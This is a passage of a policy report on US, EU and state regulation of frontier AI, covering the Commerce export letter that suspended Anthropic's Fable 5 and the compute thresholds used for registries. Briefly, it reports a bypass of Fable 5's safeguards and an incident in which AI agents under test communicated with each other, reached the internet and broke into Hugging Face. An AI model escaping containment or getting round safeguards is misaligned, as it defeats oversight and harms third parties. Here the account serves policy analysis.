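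The wireless proposal was still pending in August. Only one item on the FCC's published agenda that month had "artificial intelligence" in its title, and it concerned robocalls and unwanted texts. However, the agenda includes only rules likely to affect many small businesses.

The argument over state AI laws has moved toward Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the year's main attempts at preemption as the executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, none of which is a statute. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that at a December 1 panel in Washington, the head of a technology trade group wanted one national standard, while a Republican state lawmaker from Utah wanted states to keep control over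 matters such as deepfakes and fraud.

An FCC standard could still leave the public with less information about frontier models. The executive order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and a federal form written mainly to displace state laws would probably require less disclosure than the strictest of them. If a court later struck the standard down, states could enforce their own reporting laws again, but nobody could recover the reports that developers had not filed in the meantime.

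## Export licenses applied to access to AI models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used its old export licensing system to restrict access to two frontier AI models. It told Anthropic, an American developer, to get an export license before giving any foreign national access to the models, which were its newest. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone that evening. Users had never received a copy of either model, so it is doubtful that there was any export to license.

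### Licenses for goods and know-how

Export controls are meant to keep militarily useful technology away from rivals. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American system for items with both civilian and military uses, such as precision machine tools and advanced chips. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorizes BIS to keep a Commerce Control List and to require licenses for exporting the items on it, as Congress's auditor, GAO, explains in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

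Each entry on the list describes a kind of item, and whether an exporter needs a license usually depends on where the item is going. A chip that needs a license for China may not need one for Canada. A manufacturer applies for a license when it wants to make a particular export, and doesn't have to register a product just because it fits an entry, so registration is closer to being by transaction than by product.

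Controls on goods alone would be easy to get around, because an engineer who can't ship a machine can still explain how to build one. The regulations therefore also cover "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. If a company in Texas shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, that counts as an export to China. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, and many deemed export licenses concern scientific research.

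BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement that is not on the published list. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. BIS keeps the letters private, and published restrictions often follow. Secrecy makes sense for these sales because a buyer who heard about a ban in advance could stock up.

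### The rule on model weights

The Biden administration put model weights on the control list in its final week, in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule, which was mostly about chips, created an entry for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The entry excluded models whose weights anyone could already download. Heron, trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, would have been just below the threshold.

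The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. A year later, GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect, though people often write as if it ended with the announcement. Commerce had only told its staff not to enforce it. Commerce did not formally repeal the rule until late 2026, as *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reported on December 2.

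When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026, its regulations still had an entry for model weights, but its officials had orders to ignore it. Reviving the entry would have been embarrassing, since the department had called the rule "ill-conceived". The entry also would not have covered ordinary users, who never receive the weights.

### Eighteen days in June

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order on frontier AI and cybersecurity. It directed officials to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.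 Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

The order also specified that nothing in its section on frontier models authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this disclaimer covered only that section, and a later clause preserved agencies' existing legal powers. Commerce therefore remained free to use export controls.

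Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both built on the same model, a week later, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners defending computer systems.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, he told the company to apply for a license before exporting either of two of its AI models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied that night but objected, in its *Statement on the US government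 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), to what it called the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

Two weeks of negotiation followed, and on June 26 Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 from the license requirement for certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In export control, the term ordinarily refers to the risk of goods ending up with the wrong buyer. The public version, Fable 5, remained unavailable.

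Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he did not define either condition.

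Lutnick's public explanation was that officials had been ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). "Alignment" in this sense is about as vague as the "public interest" standard in radio law.

### What the government and Anthropic said about the danger

Both sides agree that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and that the government learned of it. They disagree about how much the workaround mattered.

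David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes. Sacks said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. By his account, the export letter was a reluctant last resort.

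Anthropic said the bypass had exposed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that several less capable models had identified the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refused harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also reported that government testers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

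Anthropic's account is easier to check because it named the models it compared, most of which others can test. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in a lawsuit over the order. But Anthropic was defending its main product, and the government may have had information it couldn't publish. One news report, based on a single source, suggested that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this concern with it.

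Even if Anthropic's account is accurate, the order could still be defensible, depending on what export controls are for. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two theories. On an incremental-risk theory, the government should restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something new. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is a strong argument against the order on this theory. On a capability theory, a dangerous ability justifies control even if other models have it, because waiting for proof that the ability is new may mean acting after it has spread.

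The capability theory would be easier for officials to apply, because they would not need to know what every other model can do, but here it would cover too many models. If an ability that Haiku 4.5 shares were enough to justify restricting Fable 5, it would be enough to justify restricting most models on the market, yet Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict others with similar abilities.

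### Is a reply an export?

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things an export control on AI could cover: a model's weights, some of its outputs, and any access to it at all. The law fits some of these much better than others.

| What Commerce might control | Fit with existing export law | Who would need a license if it applied to Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Good | Anyone sending a copy abroad, and the developer for foreign staff who handle the weights |
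| Dangerous outputs | Arguable | The developer, for foreign users who ask for certain kinds of help |
| All access | Poor | The developer, for every foreign user |

Model weights fit export licensing best because they can be moved. Someone who obtains them can run a copy of the model anywhere, much as someone who obtains a chip design can have the chip made. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the regulations' definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, and that the word had nothing to do with AI. A control on weights would mainly affect a developer's foreign engineers, some of whom might be best able to fix a security problem.

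Treating a model's outputs as exports is a less familiar idea. If Heron explained to a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation might itself be controlled technology, just as it would be if an engineer wrote it in an email. This seems right for a narrow class of answers, but it doesn't justify blocking harmless uses such as translating a menu. To justify a total ban on this basis, Commerce would have to argue that the developer's filters were too weak to block the dangerous answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick's letter never mentioned outputs or identified any controlled item that those outputs would help someone make.

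Lutnick's restriction applies to access. When a user in Toronto gets a reply, the text of the reply crosses the border, but the model does not. For a foreign student in Boston, nothing crosses a border, so Commerce has to show a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* (2016), a release is an inspection that reveals the technology, or a spoken or written exchange of it, but a student who asks Heron to summarize a lease learns nothing about how Heron works.

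Commerce's best answer is probably that foreign rivals could use a model's replies to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers do this. If rivals can reproduce much of a model's ability from enough of its replies, giving them access starts to resemble a slow transfer of the technology.

The Harvard Law Review essay answers the distillation argument with an analogy to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. With a lot of effort, a skilled person can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. The analogy is imperfect because distilling a model may be much more practical than reconstructing a large program. But the distillation argument would justify limits on suspicious mass querying far more easily than a ban on a single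 question.

BIS's past statements are an even bigger problem for Commerce. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that many members thought it had none, although Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt. Even so, BIS's situation looks similar to that of the FDA, whose past denials that it could regulate cigarettes hurt it badly in the Supreme Court.

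The provisions that Lutnick cited don't fit a worldwide ban either. One lets BIS notify a company that it needs a license where there is a risk of military-intelligence use involving a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. That doesn't seem to cover a user such as a Canadian paralegal. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had conducted the interagency review and given the public notice that the statute requires for such controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

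Sanctions law covers services, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But it may not be a better basis for controlling access to models, because it protects "informational materials", which may well include a chatbot's replies. A control on weights is legally sound, and a control on some outputs is at least arguable, but the critics have a much better reading of the rules on access itself.

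### A lawsuit that ended before a ruling

Anthropic did not sue the government over the order, but its customer Legion LegalTech did, on June 23. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion claimed that Commerce had exceeded its authority under both the export statute and the emergency-powers law behind sanctions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

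Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. As a result, no court has decided whether access to a model is an export. Commerce and the next company to receive such a letter will be able to make all the same arguments again.

A court ruling would be hard to get in any case. The export statute exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary law for challenging federal agencies in court. A challenger has to show that the order violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the department's powers, which is harder than the challenge that defeated the FDA over tobacco. An order may also end before a court can rule on it. Legion sued 11 days after the order, and the order was gone a week later. A developer that plans to release many more models also has good reason to negotiate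 instead of suing, just as a drug company wants to stay on good terms with the FDA.

### What happened to the next models

On June 26, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned an open launch but, at the government's request, instead gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. No export letter to OpenAI is publicly known.

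The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The tests that decide which models the framework covers are classified. A developer may learn from officials whether the framework covers its model, but the public and smaller companies can't look up the threshold.

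On September 29, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The commitments do not change export law, so Commerce could still send another letter like the one in June.

BIS meanwhile regulated another kind of remote access, the renting of computing, in a more conventional way. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop companies from renting abroad the computing they may not import. The rule controls what the owner of a chip may use it for, and chips are plainly on the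 control list, so BIS did not have to argue that renting computing time is itself an export. BIS also published the text, so a data center operator in Malaysia can work out whether it needs a license.

### Is the system a license in disguise?

Both the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the libertarian Cato Institute think the United States now licenses frontier models. The Center for American Progress argues that the June order, the export letter, the GPT-5.6 delay and the secret framework together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Cato's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026) calls the current arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". Londoño dislikes FDA-style approval but thinks this arrangement is worse, because the FDA has to give technical reasons and a company can contest them.

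The administration says that its framework is voluntary and that the June letter dealt with one urgent security problem. Some facts support this. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 without asking for a license, and the restrictions ended within three weeks, after the company had added a filter. If the government had wanted a permanent veto, it could have kept the restrictions in place much longer.

However, the four questions that helped classify China's registry have uncomfortable answers here. A company may be able to launch a model without the government's agreement, but officials can stop it afterwards. They have published no criteria, and none of Lutnick's letters offered a hearing or an appeal. China does slightly better on these last two points, since it at least publishes a national standard with pass marks.

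Anthropic says it worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards. If so, Londoño goes too far when he writes that the Fable case shows what happens to companies that do not submit to the voluntary tests. The case would instead show that taking part did not protect Anthropic, which may be a worse problem for the framework because it gives developers less reason to volunteer.

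The sequence of requests is better evidence of de facto licensing. If Sacks is right, officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw a model, Anthropic refused, and the government then issued an order backed by criminal penalties. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to limit a launch, and it agreed. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to be cautious, but it could hardly have ignored what had just happened to its main competitor. In practice, both companies needed the government's permission for at least those few weeks. The framework that determines whether they still need it is not public.

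Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to rule out. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, when it labeled the company a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. That doesn't prove the order was retaliation, but without a published standard, Commerce can't easily show that it would have treated another company the same way. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, early access to a new model before an election as a "trusted partner".

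### The case for an emergency power

The government should still be able to act quickly. Suppose someone finds a bypass that actually lets an unskilled user shut down hospital networks, and the developer refuses to withdraw the model. An export letter can take effect the same evening, whereas public rulemaking takes months and a lawsuit after the attack would come too late for the patients.

Many of the critics accept this. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It proposes that Congress create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. One bill now in Congress would let the Commerce Secretary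 issue emergency orders directly.

Such a power should probably not depend on nationality. An American could do just as much harm with a dangerous bypass, and Commerce had to describe a safety problem as an export problem only because export law was the tool it had. An expiry date would also help. Lutnick's requirement lasted "until further notice", so it was up to Anthropic to get it lifted. If an order lapsed after, say, 14 days unless officials gave a judge their evidence, the government could still act on a Friday night but would have to explain its decision while the evidence still mattered. Classified evidence would make the hearing harder to run, though judges already handle it in other national security cases.

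A less drastic improvement is possible under current law. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put models with certain technical characteristics in the control list's temporary category for new technologies. Developers would then know in advance what concerns the government. This would work only for items that export law covers, so it would be much safer legally for model weights than for access to models.

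### An export letter for Heron

If Commerce heard that someone had bypassed Heron's safeguards, it could send the developer a letter and expect the model to be offline within hours, regardless of how much computing went into training it. None of the other systems considered so far can act that fast against a model already in use. Foreign engineers in the developer's own offices would lose access along with foreign customers, so export law can reach a model during the months of internal use that most registries miss.

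But Commerce would first have to learn of the problem. The developer files nothing when it trains Heron, starts using it internally or releases it, unless it wants to make an export it knows needs a license. In Anthropic's case, the warning came from another company. Export law would not require a developer to tell anyone about a dangerous ability it found in its own unreleased model.

The letter would also leave Americans free to use Heron for anything. Fable 5 became unavailable in the United States only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. A developer that checked passports could have kept serving every citizen and permanent resident, including any who wanted to attack a hospital. Ordinary criminal law would still apply to them, but it punishes attacks after they happen. If Heron's developer had published the weights, the letter could not shut off access to the model.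 Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that even the 2025 rule did not cover such models, because nobody can contain a file that has already spread around the world.

Whatever officials learned about Heron would be hard for anyone else to use, because BIS does not publish its letters. The public knows the wording of the one to Anthropic because Bloomberg obtained a copy. By contrast, the FDA publishes a summary when it clears a device, and China lists the models it has accepted. If another developer's model had the same weakness a year later, the developer could not look up what the government had found in Heron or which fix it had accepted.

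## Which models must be registered: size, release and company thresholds

Officials can use an export letter to take a model offline within hours, but only once they know about the problem. A registry should help them learn of it sooner, and how much sooner depends on what triggers registration. Some laws base the trigger on a property of the product, as when a country registers only boats above a certain length. Others base it on an event, such as a sale or a public release, or on the company, as banking law does when it puts heavier duties on larger banks.

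China's filing rules, device clearance and drug approval apply mainly when a particular event occurs. The newer European and American laws on frontier models start with a property of the model, its training compute, and then add tests of release or company size. The compute threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California and New York. Heron, at 8 × 10²⁵, is above the European threshold but below the American ones.

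### The EU's database and its notification duty

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, grew out of product-safety law. Under that law, the maker of a toy or a lift checks the product against legal requirements, sometimes with an outside inspector, then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark before selling it. The Act applies the same steps to "high-risk" AI systems, which it defines mostly by their purpose, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers, marking exams or assessing asylum claims.

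Before selling a system for one of these purposes, the provider must normally register itself and the system in an EU database. The entry gives the system's name and intended purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and the countries where it is on sale. Public authorities that use such systems must register too. Most entries are public, but those on policing, migration and border control go into a closed section.

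A general assistant such as Heron does not belong in this database, because its developer offers it for none of the listed purposes. If another firm built a hiring tool on Heron, that firm would register the tool, but the form has no field for the underlying model. So officials who learned of a fault in Heron could not use the database to find the products that depend on it, a weakness the FDA's device list shares.

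Providers must make a short entry in the database even if they conclude that their system is not high-risk despite working in a listed area, for example because it only sorts documents. The European Commission's simplification package, proposed in November 2025, would have dropped this requirement, but lawmakers kept it in their 2026 compromise. That seems right, since the entry may be the only public record of a company's decision that the main rules don't apply to its system. The package did postpone the rules for the listed areas to December 2027, so the database will be of limited use until then.

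The package did not change the duty on the largest models. Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that the model will reach it. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of business users.

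The notice goes to the Commission and not into the public database. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current. The Commission published no list in 2025, although the duty had applied since August of that year. Without a list, a hospital choosing a model can't check whether the provider has notified the Commission about it.

The notification duty can apply very early in a model's development. If Heron's training ran at a steady pace, it passed 10²⁵ operations one-eighth of the way through, and its developer must have known from the start that it would. The Commission would therefore hear about Heron before the three months of internal use. But the duty falls on companies that place models on the European market, and the Act's definition excludes models used only for research and development before release. A developer that never intended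 to offer Heron in Europe would not have to notify the Commission.

### Filing with California and registering with New York

California passed the first American law on frontier models, SB 53, in September 2025. Goodwin (2025) describes it as a milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed a year earlier. SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

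SB 53 does not create a registry. Any covered developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, with details such as the release date, languages and intended uses, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Large developers must also publish their framework for managing catastrophic risks. The statute, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

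Developers give the state some information in confidence. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger to life, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office otherwise deals mainly with wildfires, floods and earthquakes, so it knows how to act on a warning but has much less experience judging whether a risk assessment of an AI model is sound.

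New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, comes closer to a traditional registry. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains that the legislature's first version covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Lawmakers later replaced that test with California's combination of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. According to IRMI, the act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

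Large developers must register with a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office opened its online portal on November 10, 2026. The attorney general enforces the law and announced a special unit to do so a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

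| | EU duty on the largest models | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Company test | None | $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties | $500 million in revenue, for registration and the framework |
| What the authority receives | Notice of each model | Summaries of internal-use risks; incident reports | The company's registration; incident reports |
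| Who receives it | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Applies from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

A financial regulator is a plausible choice because it already supervises companies whose products change constantly and is used to keeping their secrets. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes extending this reuse by having states exchange confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already have. Each state would then not need to build its own secure channel, though the officials who read the reports would still need to understand them.

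New York's incident reports are due within 72 hours, but the public won't see them because the law exempts them from public records requests. The law also defines incidents fairly narrowly. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), it counts loss of control of a model or theft of its weights if the result is death or bodily injury. If a model escaped its test environment and broke into another company's computers but nobody got hurt, that might not qualify under either heading.

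### Frontier models below 10²⁶

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases considerably fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier, which contradicts the assumption behind both state laws that the most capable models take more than 10²⁶ operations.

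This is because training methods have improved very quickly. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports Kaplan's prediction that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run, even if it put no limits on the pace of its research. Computing would still matter enormously, but developers would use much of it to run experiments and generate training data.

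The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations. One such model would be enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer in California and New York. Anthropic would still not have to publish transparency reports for its smaller models, however capable, because those reports are required only for models above the threshold. A buyer in Sacramento could therefore find no report on the Claude model she uses, even though the largest one has a report.

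According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents with some safeguards turned off. The agents found a way to communicate with each other, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McCandlish also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures, so it is unclear how he knew whether OpenAI's model was below the threshold.

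Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish thinks the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes the company trains more efficiently and so has more models between the proposed threshold and the current one. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, though compliance would still be hardest for small competitors.

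David Sacks, who defended the June export order, made that objection to Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would use the lower threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as writing that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". At the end of November, he estimated that leading models used about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's figures, published four days later, show that this estimate is far too high for most of Anthropic's models.

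Sacks's worry about startups is more persuasive than his number. Computing gets cheaper, so any fixed compute threshold will eventually cover ordinary companies. But a revenue test like California's removes most of the problem. A startup with $20 million in revenue could train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and still be exempt from the heavier duties. Lowering the compute threshold and keeping the revenue test would make more sense than leaving the threshold where frontier models can fall below it.

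### Why legislators keep using compute

Compute is still used as a threshold despite this criticism, mainly because a developer knows it in advance. The preamble to the EU's AI Act argues that training a large model takes a lot of planning, including reserving computers, so a provider can tell before training ends whether the model will exceed the threshold. For example, a developer that plans to train a model with 450 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens can use the Commission's approximation for training compute to estimate that this will take about 8 × 10²⁵ operations. It could file that figure before training starts.

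No test of abilities is available that early. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would also give companies a reason to avoid investigating what their models can do, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The registry design by McKernon and colleagues has a mild form of this problem, because its lower threshold can depend on a test result.

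Operations are hard to count, though, and Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that a statute has to settle. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and it isn't clear whether the wasted work should count. Developers may also use one model to write training data for the next, and a statute has to say whether the operations used to write that data count. If a model learns continuously from use, its total keeps rising for as long as it has customers.

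How a law counts training compute can decide whether it applies. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the main training run, 1.5 × 10²⁵ for later reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate training data. The total is 8.5 × 10²⁵ without the generated data and 1.05 × 10²⁶ with it. The Commission's guidelines include generated data. California's statute includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning but doesn't mention generated data, so the developer could reasonably leave it out.

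A compute threshold also doesn't account for what happens after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which did much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming because it reasoned at length before answering. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in those subjects and almost certainly took far less than 10²⁶ operations to train. As critics argue, compute is becoming a worse guide to ability.

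Another property might do better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss generally means a more capable model. It reflects improvements in training methods, which a count of operations ignores. But Kaplan objects that it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning afterwards. 机器之心 gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from an index that combines many tests of ability:

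| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A registry that covered every model with a loss below 0.88 would include GPT-4.5 but leave out o1 and o3, which are more capable. Kaplan adds that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside, since customers never see that number. To make a model look worse on the ability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. An index would be harder to game, but the score is available only after training, when the developer may already be using the model.

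Regulators should probably use compute to decide who files a first notice, and ability for everything after that. A developer planning a training run above 10²⁵ operations would notify the government, much as the 2023 reporting order required above 10²⁶. Test results would then decide which models needed a full entry. Most notices would concern unremarkable models, but a one-page form takes little work to fill in.

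### Registering the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a law that would apply to companies rather than to individual models. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that only five to ten American firms are at the frontier. The law would apply to everything a covered company did, including work on models too small to meet any compute threshold.

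Ball and Ramakrishnan's main argument is that AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because a model's safety depends on the filters, monitoring and security around it, all of which the developer can change at any time. Regulators can examine drugs one product at a time because what a maker does after a drug leaves the factory doesn't usually make it more dangerous. A bank's safe product, however, can quickly become risky if the bank's own controls fail.

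Some dangers also aren't tied to a particular model. A developer might fail to stop a spy from stealing a training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety tests. A registry of models has nowhere to record either problem, but regulators can use a registry of companies to ask who is responsible for security and who approves new uses of AI inside the firm.

The company approach would also make it less important to decide when a changed model becomes a new one, a question that device regulators and the Commission struggle with. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could report at regular intervals on major new abilities in any model it is training, storing or using. Between reports, it would disclose decisions likely to bring a large gain in ability. The duty would be the same whether the company called the result a new model or an update.

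Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the two main objections. One is that companies could split themselves up to stay below the spending threshold. This doesn't seem very serious, because courts and regulators have long experience of treating related companies as one, and it would be hard for a frontier developer to hide. California and New York already count affiliates' revenue.

The harder objection is that dangerous models may come from companies that spend much less. If a small firm can copy a frontier model's abilities a year later for $30 million, a list of the biggest spenders will omit that firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for the many risky systems that might exist behind the frontier. A compute threshold has the same problem, as does almost any trigger meant to spare small companies.

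The state laws combine model size with company revenue. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has trained a large model, and the heavier duties apply only if it also has a large revenue. Revenue is the weakest part of this test, because a company can build a frontier model before selling anything. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors, spent $3 billion on research and had no customers would not be a large developer in either state, and New York would not register it. A spending test would cover it in its first year, and the original version of New York's law would probably have covered it too.

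### Models that nobody releases

Requiring registration at release has practical advantages. Release is public and has a date, and it is when strangers can start misusing a model. A release trigger also leaves out the many experimental models that developers train and soon delete, which would make the registry long and nearly useless. For most products, outsiders have little interest in what a company does in its own laboratory.

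Frontier AI is different because developers use their best models internally before anyone else can, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Kaplan published scores for three unreleased Claude models alongside the released ones. Anthropic's strongest public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on an ability index, while internal models from September and November scored 181.8 and 186.3 on the same index. Anthropic is using the November model internally. A registry that opened an entry at release would list Fable 5.2 as Anthropic's best model and omit the two stronger ones.

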